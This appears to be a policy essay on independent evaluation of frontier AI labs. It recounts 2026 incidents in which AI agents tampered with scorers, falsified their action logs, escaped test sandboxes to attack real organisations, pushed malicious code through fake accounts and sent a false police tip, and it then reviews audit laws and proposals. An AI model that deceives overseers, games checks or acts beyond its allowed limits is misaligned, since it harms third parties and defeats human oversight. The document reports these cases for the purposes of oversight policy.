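About 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack, according to Greenblatt's summary (2026). OpenAI emphasises in its report that the agents were looking for solutions to the test, but the outside team found that the agents' most common reason for joining was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it. Hiding the solutions better would not stop an agent that was trying to fool the scorer.

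OpenAI's staff found things that the outside team could not have learned from one week of transcripts. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Training records also showed that agents had increasingly probed systems they were not supposed to touch and had sometimes been rewarded for it. Outsiders would have needed access to months of training data to establish this.

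The investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI supplied, nearly all from the week OpenAI had defined as relevant. Their agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the intrusion went and how well OpenAI responded. The August investigation therefore did not assess the decision on 27 June to let the test continue, though stopping it then was probably OpenAI's best chance to prevent the break-in.

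Even an honest developer may supply unreliable logs. In more than 7% of the transcripts, agents deliberately falsified the output of some of their actions. The examples the team saw were easy to spot, and it found no sign that agents had altered that week's underlying records. METR (2026) warned in October that AI systems could cover up misbehaviour and recommended protecting logging tools as critical infrastructure.

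### A failure that an outside evaluator caused

In late July AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. It had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure what the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 actions across ten runs that went beyond the test's limits. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake people to vouch for it.

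Reuters (2026) identified the person who had exposed the attempt as Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas. He was looking for projects that would improve his CV when he noticed the code and posted a public warning. The agent argued with him through two fake accounts. Demir began to doubt himself, but he checked his suspicions with Anthropic's Claude chatbot and stood by his warning. The project's maintainer then rejected the code.

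AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned activity began, and stopped every run within an hour. The agent was still active when Demir challenged it, so he probably noticed the attack before AISI did. He could notice and challenge it because anyone can read the project's code and comment on changes. If the agent had targeted a private company's software, a student outside the company could not have seen the attack.

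AISI then told GitHub, which hosts the project, and they worked together to remove what the agent had left behind. Microsoft owns GitHub and holds shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI, but nothing in AISI's account suggests that this made GitHub reluctant to help.

AISI is independent, since it belongs to the government and sells no models, but its test was still unsafe. It had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked, and some of its instructions misled them into believing the task had no permitted solution. AISI acknowledged that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough. It published on 4 August, a week after finding the problem.

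AISI and Anthropic have since studied Mythos 5's behaviour separately. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often attacked people even in situations where, if asked directly, it said this would cause real harm. It also gave invalid reasons for believing that the people were simulated. Anthropic did not play down the conduct in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which calls it "a severe form of dishonesty".

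Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two possible explanations are better training and greater awareness of being tested. Anthropic has a commercial reason to prefer the first. AISI also has a stake, because focusing on the model's faults draws attention away from the faults in its test. AISI (2026) describes Anthropic's analysis as independent of its own, so readers at least have two interpretations to compare.

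In September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. The timing does not prove that Anthropic was reacting to the incident, and AISI was improving its security around then. But the release shows that even a government evaluator may not get to test a developer's next model.

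### Anthropic's search through old tests

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to look for similar failures. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and found three incidents by the next day. Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations, and the earliest cases dated from April. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July and published its account three days later.

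Anthropic had therefore held the evidence for about three months but needed only a day to find it once it looked. The two victims it could reach had not noticed anything, so Hugging Face's success does not mean that victims usually detect such attacks. One outside check, the public software registry PyPI, automatically removed a malicious package that Claude had uploaded, but only after 15 systems had downloaded and run it.

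Irregular, an outside evaluator that builds test environments for Anthropic, also played a part in these failures. It had left its machines connected to the internet, while Anthropic had told Claude in its instructions that they were not. Each company had misunderstood the arrangement, and neither noticed the connection. This was a common-cause failure, since one false assumption made the checks at both companies fail.

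By September Anthropic had found a fourth incident, also in a test from this partner. It then widened its search to 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic used Claude to read 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged, and found no further cases as serious. No outside evaluator has yet reported a search on this scale. But using Claude to check Claude's behaviour creates another possible shared weakness, because the model reading the transcripts might accept the same actions as the model it was checking. An outsider could test this by having people or a different company's model read a random sample of the transcripts.

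Anthropic also introduced software that can block an agent's attempt to escape a test, end the task and alert a person, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Irregular or METR could recommend such a control, but only Anthropic could install it across its own tests.

Anthropic first described the three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had been told it was in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues' later results make that explanation less reassuring for Mythos 5. The model had uploaded the malicious package after explaining away evidence that it was on the real internet, much as it later did in AISI's test. The pattern was easier to recognise because a second organisation had studied the same model.

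### The police tip

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed less severe failures from tests and ordinary internal use. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four kinds, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website and getting around restrictions on data. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Anthropic notified the agencies and briefed the White House, which then directed AI companies to secure their systems.

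Anthropic did not name the organisations involved because it wanted to avoid exposing their weaknesses and some had asked for anonymity. Fortune reported in October that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The police had the tip but presumably could not tell that an AI model had written it. Hugging Face could see from its logs that an AI had attacked it, but not whose AI it was. In both cases, identifying the source required the developer's records. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of its cases to be minimal, but the police's reaction suggests that those affected may disagree.

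### What METR's reviews of Anthropic add

An outsider would not come across a weak argument in a developer's safety case by accident, the way Demir came across the malicious code. METR has looked for such weaknesses by reviewing Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR published five of these reviews between October 2025 and November 2026.

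METR found weaknesses in these reports and in Anthropic's internal monitoring that the company had not caught in its own checks. So an outsider with inside access can improve on insiders' work, even when the insiders have far more information.

These reviews are too slow to interrupt an incident. OpenAI's agents spent less than three days inside Hugging Face. METR published its review of part of Anthropic's February report on 8 May, and its two reviews of the August report on 20 October and 5 November. Anthropic issues these reports every three to six months, so a review may appear shortly before the next report.

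Scheduled tests can also cover the wrong model. On 26 June METR published a summary of its test of GPT-5.6 Sol. The security alert came the next day, and OpenAI's staff decided it did not require them to stop ExploitGym. The later investigation attributed only about 5% of the activity in the Hugging Face attack to GPT-5.6 Sol, and most of the rest to a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. This supports Apollo Research's argument that evaluators need access to internal models, including during development.

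More access would also give more organisations secrets to protect. In August, METR disclosed two security incidents of its own. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

### Failures missing from the record

Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that the public knows about the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins only because the companies chose to disclose them. Freedman runs an organisation that campaigns for independent verification. The claim is accurate for Anthropic, since the victims it reached had noticed nothing. It is too strong for OpenAI, because Hugging Face published before OpenAI did, though it could not yet name the attacker.

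Hugging Face's disclosure may also have helped expose other failures. OpenAI made its own disclosure five days later, and Anthropic began its review two days after that. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion or kept quiet, Anthropic might not have searched its old tests when it did. One independent checkpoint can therefore help expose failures at more than one company.

The five cases in the table cannot show whether insiders or outsiders detect more failures. Outsiders noticed first when agents attacked something those outsiders were already watching, and developers found the other failures in records that only they and their partners held. The table omits failures that nobody noticed or that a developer found and kept secret. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wants companies to log every incident and have independent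 researchers investigate the worst.

Good logs might also allow a rough estimate of how many failures remain hidden. Ecologists count fish by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many of the marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same arithmetic works for two teams that search separately for failures:

estimated total = found by insiders × found by outsiders ÷ found by both

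Suppose insiders find 20 failures, outsiders find 10, and five are on both lists. The estimated total is 40. Together the teams have found 25, so about 15 remain hidden.

The estimate is reliable only if the searches are independent. If the developer gives the outsiders logs that mostly cover incidents it already knows about, eight of their ten findings might match its own. The estimate would then fall to 25 failures, with only three undiscovered, even though the true number had not changed.

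## Laws and proposals that would separate the functions

A law could stop one company from owning several layers, prevent developers from choosing their own evaluators, or require developers to let outsiders check their work. The US state laws passed so far take the third approach, which is the mildest, and several only make it easier for developers to arrange outside checks if they want them.

### Barring common ownership

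The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have argued for structural separation in AI, which would limit a company to one line of business or a set number of them. The FTC's *Tech Summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) includes Sitaraman's remarks on the proposal at a public event in January 2024. He called it "very clean and administrable", since a regulator would only need to check which businesses a company runs, not how its divisions treat one another. The Glass-Steagall Act imposed a similar separation on US banks in 1933.

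Sitaraman's main concern was competition, because a company that controls chips or computing power can favour its own products. Sitaraman also worried about oversight, because a government that depends on a few companies for its own computing might hesitate to act against them, so it too would have a conflict of interest when checking them. Corey Quinn, a consultant on cloud costs, pointed out that when businesses ran their own data centres, failures were more common but did not hit everyone at once.

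Another speaker, the chip entrepreneur Dave Rauchwerk, complained that a cloud company with its own chips can look into their memory and see what customers are running. He worried about these companies copying their customers' ideas. If his claim is right, such a company could also spot dangerous work that an ordinary provider would miss, and separation would remove that ability. Contracts and encryption often prevent this kind of inspection, so the loss might be small.

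The rule Sitaraman described would split Google's AI laboratory from its cloud business. It might not affect Amazon's stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI, because Sitaraman described limits on what a company operates, not on the shares it holds. Even a ban on shareholdings would leave Anthropic's cloud contracts in place, so its providers would still lose money by cutting it off. The rule also would not cover an evaluator with a consulting business unless the rule listed evaluation as a separate line of business.

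Separation would have drawbacks. Cloud companies supplied much of the early money behind OpenAI and Anthropic. The largest developers can now raise money elsewhere, as Anthropic's stock-market listing showed, but a new developer might struggle to do so. Google would have to run its models on another company's machines, which would give thieves another place to attack. Engineers who design chips and models together would have to work through contracts, and a developer might need another company's help to shut down a runaway agent.

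Breaking up integrated companies has drawbacks that are hard to justify on safety grounds alone, because there is only weak evidence that ownership makes checkers miss failures. A newly independent cloud provider would also have no duty to look for dangers or report them. The case for breakups therefore rests mostly on competition.

### A common fund for evaluators

Kalkar and colleagues would leave ownership unchanged but stop developers from choosing their evaluators. They propose a compulsory fund to pay for independent verification organisations, which are evaluators approved by an oversight body. Developers would pay fees in advance, scaled to how much work their models are likely to need. A fund administrator would choose, assign and pay the evaluators. Neither developers nor evaluators would help govern the fund.

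Evaluators would bid for each job by submitting a plan that sets out the question, the methods and the evidence they need. The administrator would compare prices only among plans that were good enough. A developer could object that an evaluator had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but could not pick the replacement. The evaluator would be owed its fee for completing agreed stages of work, whatever it found.

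The proposal borrows from how the US funds its audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Public companies must by law cover the regulator's costs, but each still hires its own auditor, so the proposed fund would go further. A closer match is the power of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority to appoint a "skilled person" to review a firm and make the firm pay. Kalkar and colleagues also considered the trust that funds Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta initially put $130 million into the trust, but the board depends on Meta to keep adding money.

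The fund resembles the one in the Gujarat pollution-audit experiment. It would even include a reserve for repeating evaluations, which neither the developer nor the original evaluator could veto. But the Gujarat experiment assigned auditors at random, while a committee would choose the AI evaluators. A committee can match an evaluator's skills to the job, but the industry can also lobby it.

Kalkar and colleagues would not pay evaluators more for finding more failures. This conflicts with economists' models of collusion, in which checkers are rewarded for bad news but usually cannot invent evidence. In AI, a bounty could encourage evaluators to report faults that do not exist. Gujarat avoided this problem by paying for accuracy.

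The proposal would also bar evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate, as US law bars auditors from selling certain services to their audit clients. Goodfire could not both help OpenAI debug its training and evaluate the results. The ban might not stop Accenture from evaluating Anthropic, because Accenture sells Claude-based services mainly to other businesses. The administrator would have to treat those sales as a separate conflict of interest.

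*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests a less drastic rule, with strict boundaries between a firm's auditing and its consulting. This is closer to the EU's rule for funds' depositaries, which lets a prime broker do both jobs if it keeps them apart. It also recommends that auditors avoid depending on any one client. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees counts as a threat to its independence. Frontier AI has so few developers that evaluators would find it hard to stay below these thresholds. An evaluator with six equal clients would get about 17% of its income from each, and would need at least ten to get down to 10%.

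No pooled fund for paying AI auditors exists yet. Brundage and colleagues list regulator-run pools and industry levies as possible ways to pay them, along with fees from insurers or business customers. They do not recommend one because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work, but they want the industry to start moving away from direct payment by developers before the end of 2026.

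### Illinois's annual audits

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. California and New York had already imposed safety and reporting duties on large developers, but Illinois went further by requiring an annual outside audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

The audits begin in 2028. They apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Each must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the act defines as risks of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the plan and met the related duties, and assesses the developer's internal controls.

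The developer chooses and pays the auditor, much as a US investment adviser chooses the accountant who checks its clients' assets. The payment cannot depend on the result. The act also forbids the audit if either side "has a financial interest in the other party". This would stop Meta from hiring Scale AI, which it partly owns, and Anthropic from hiring Amazon.

The act does not define a financial interest, so it is much less clear how the clause would apply to a business partner. Ordinary audit fees cannot count, because the act allows them. A firm like Accenture could argue that the clause covers shares and loans, not money from other business with the developer. The attorney general could answer that a firm with a billion-dollar joint programme plainly has an interest in its partner's success. The clause refers only to the auditor and the developer, so a testing company owned by one of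 Anthropic's shareholders might qualify as an auditor if it held no shares in Anthropic itself.

The rule for individuals is weaker. The audit report must list any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on it, but the clause does not exclude people who have them. An auditor's employee who owned shares in the developer could apparently take part if the report disclosed the shares.

The act entitles the auditor to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. If the developer also runs its own cloud, these materials could include the cloud division's records. The act could therefore partly make up for what outsiders lose when one company owns both businesses.

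The developer receives the results first. Within 30 days it must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer makes the redactions and must describe and justify them as far as it safely can. Officials can ask for the report, but the act entitles them only to a redacted version. Unlike the US custody rule, the Illinois audit clause does not require the auditor to report serious problems to the regulator.

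The act also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Members of the public can report incidents too, which would help someone like the student who noticed malicious code from the UK AI Security Institute's test. But the definition is narrow. The July break-in at Hugging Face is not known to have injured anyone or caused $1 billion in damage. It would therefore probably have counted only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, this had materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, and the test had not been designed to provoke such behaviour.

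The annual audit covers the act's section on risk plans, while the duty to report incidents is in another section. An auditor would check whether the developer had a process for identifying incidents and followed it, but would not have to check whether the developer had reported every incident to the state.

Only the attorney general can enforce the act. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $3 million penalty is at most 0.6% of annual revenue for even the smallest developer the act covers. Bad publicity from a critical audit would probably worry developers more than the fine.

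The act has one rule about ownership. From January 2027, large developers must file a disclosure statement, and privately held ones must list everyone who owns 5% or more of them. OpenAI would presumably have to name Microsoft. The listing requirement doesn't apply to publicly traded companies, which Anthropic has been since November, so it would not fill the gap in Anthropic's own list of major shareholders, which omits Amazon and Google.

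### California's approved evaluators

California passed two laws on evaluators in September 2026. SB 813 requires a state agency to decide by 2028 how evaluators can be officially designated as independent verification organizations (IVOs), according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The law states that nobody has to hire an IVO.

An IVO may take payment from the company it assesses at "reasonable market rates", as long as the amount does not depend on the result. The agency must consider whether the IVO's operations and management are independent of that company "or its affiliates", and whether the IVO keeps financial relationships from influencing its judgement. The law does not ban an IVO from selling the company other services, so Accenture could probably qualify if it convinced the agency that it managed its conflict of interest well.

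The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out the audits it covers. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor may not take on an audit if it has a "financial, business, employment, or other interest or relationship" that could reasonably be expected to impair its independence. This is the broadest independence clause in the new state laws, and it should cover both a consultancy that resells the developer's models and a cloud company that owns part of the developer.

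Licensed accountants and their firms are exempt from some of these standards if they meet certain requirements. This makes some sense, because accountants already have independence rules and a state board that can discipline them, but those rules were not written for AI evaluation. Lawmakers also dropped a ban on auditors taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final law stops them from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit, so an auditor could still hope for an offer afterwards.

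### Other states and Congress

Kalkar and colleagues describe several smaller state measures. Connecticut passed a pilot programme in May 2026 that lets the state approve up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against the state's standards. Companies take part voluntarily, and passing can help them defend themselves in court. Virginia has ordered a study of whether IVOs would be useful. A bill in Ohio would create a voluntary licence for evaluators, which the state could revoke if they lost their independence.

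Members of Congress have proposed stricter rules, though none is law as of early December. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July with support from both parties, would require the largest developers to undergo an assessment every six months by an IVO licensed by the Commerce Department. The department could in principle refuse a licence to an evaluator with too many ties to developers. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the revised version sets no binding federal safety standards, so the effect of the assessments would depend largely on what the assessors measured developers against.

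The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a federal discussion draft from June, would also require two audits a year. It would protect IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. That would make it easier to recruit evaluators, who might otherwise fear being sued over every missed fault. But fear of lawsuits may also help keep auditors honest and careful, and this protection would reduce it.

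Anthropic has circulated a bill of its own, which Politico published in October. Kalkar and colleagues report that the government could act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk" from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. The risk would have to be great enough to kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) adds that evaluators would not need a licence and that the government would have to prove its case to a court. Without licensing, officials would have less chance to reject an evaluator with a conflict of interest before it started work.

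The SAFE AI Act, another discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer. This is the closest AI equivalent to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Unlike METR at Anthropic, a government evaluator would not need the developer's goodwill to stay. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

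### The European Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, about a hundred times the highest penalty in Illinois.

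The Commission may soon use these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed that their agents had broken out of tests. Some lawyers argue that the act exempts research, which could put such tests outside the Commission's authority. If they are right, the Commission's powers would be weakest over unreleased models, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

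The EU also encourages private evaluation through its voluntary code of practice. Developers who sign it agree to independent external evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators, according to Brundage and colleagues. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed as of January 2026.

### Whom the rules would reach

The independence clauses differ most in how they treat business ties:

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Cloud provider that owns part of the developer | Evaluator with other business ties to the developer |
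|---|---|---|---|
| Structural separation | Proposal | Could not run both businesses; might keep a minority stake | Not covered |
| Common fund | Proposal | No duty to check the developer | Could not sell it advice or repairs |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits from 2028 | Could not be its auditor | Unclear |
| California SB 813 | Law; criteria due by 2028 | Could probably not qualify to assess it | Allowed if it manages the conflict |
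| California AB 1405 | Law; registration from 2029 | Could probably not audit it | Probably barred, with exceptions for accountants |

None of the measures in the table would require a cloud provider to check a developer on the basis of owning a stake in it. The laws apply to Google, Amazon and Microsoft when they build frontier models, but not when they supply or invest in another developer. A cloud provider that noticed a partner hiding a dangerous training run could still keep quiet under all of the measures. Closing this gap would require a duty to report, like the one custody rules impose on accountants.

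### The case against compulsory audits

Few people can do this work well. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. The UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff, but Apollo Research had perhaps 15 to 20. Strict independence rules would make the shortage worse, because many experts own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would therefore bar only lead auditors from holding shares in the developer and let others take part if they disclosed their holdings.

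The shortage of evaluators is a weaker objection to the Illinois act, which requires one audit a year from a few very large companies. It is a more serious problem for Kalkar and colleagues' wider aim of evaluating risky uses of AI in schools, workplaces and public services. Their fund would set aside money to train evaluators, but training takes years.

Every auditor with inside access is another possible source of leaks. Illinois lets developers require auditors to work on site and forbid them to take notes or copies. These limits protect trade secrets but make it harder for a second auditor to re-check the first auditor's work. Kalkar and colleagues would instead have an arbitrator settle disputes over access. Evaluators who mishandled secrets could lose their approval.

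Audits can also become a formality. An Illinois auditor checks whether a developer followed its own plan, and a vague plan is easier to follow than a demanding one. An earlier version of California's SB 813 would have covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard", according to a California Assembly committee's analysis. The final law defines a covered audit only as a check of the controls a company needs to comply with state law.

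Annual audits may also be too infrequent. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between a leading developer's model releases at about two months, so a company could release six models between audits. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's conclusions expire when the model or its safeguards change significantly. They also warn against relying on the amount of computing used in training to decide which models need an audit. A developer can make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer when it answers, and the Illinois threshold does not count that additional computing.

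Developers may capture the system even if they cannot choose their evaluators. Many evaluators share friends, former employers and ideas about risk with the people they assess. SB 813 requires the working groups that advise on its criteria to include engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers know the technology well, but they would be helping to write the rules for their own examiners. Some supporters of compulsory evaluation also have a stake in it. Kalkar and colleagues include staff of evaluation organisations that could receive money from the fund, and several of Brundage's co-authors work for METR, Apollo or Transluce.

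A weak audit could do more harm than none if people relied on it, as Madoff's investors relied on the SEC's examinations. An early version of SB 813 would have let courts presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved body had certified its model, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Lawmakers dropped the presumption, and under the final law an audit is relevant evidence but does not decide the case. Kalkar and colleagues would also let evaluators report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so that a developer could not pass by withholding information.
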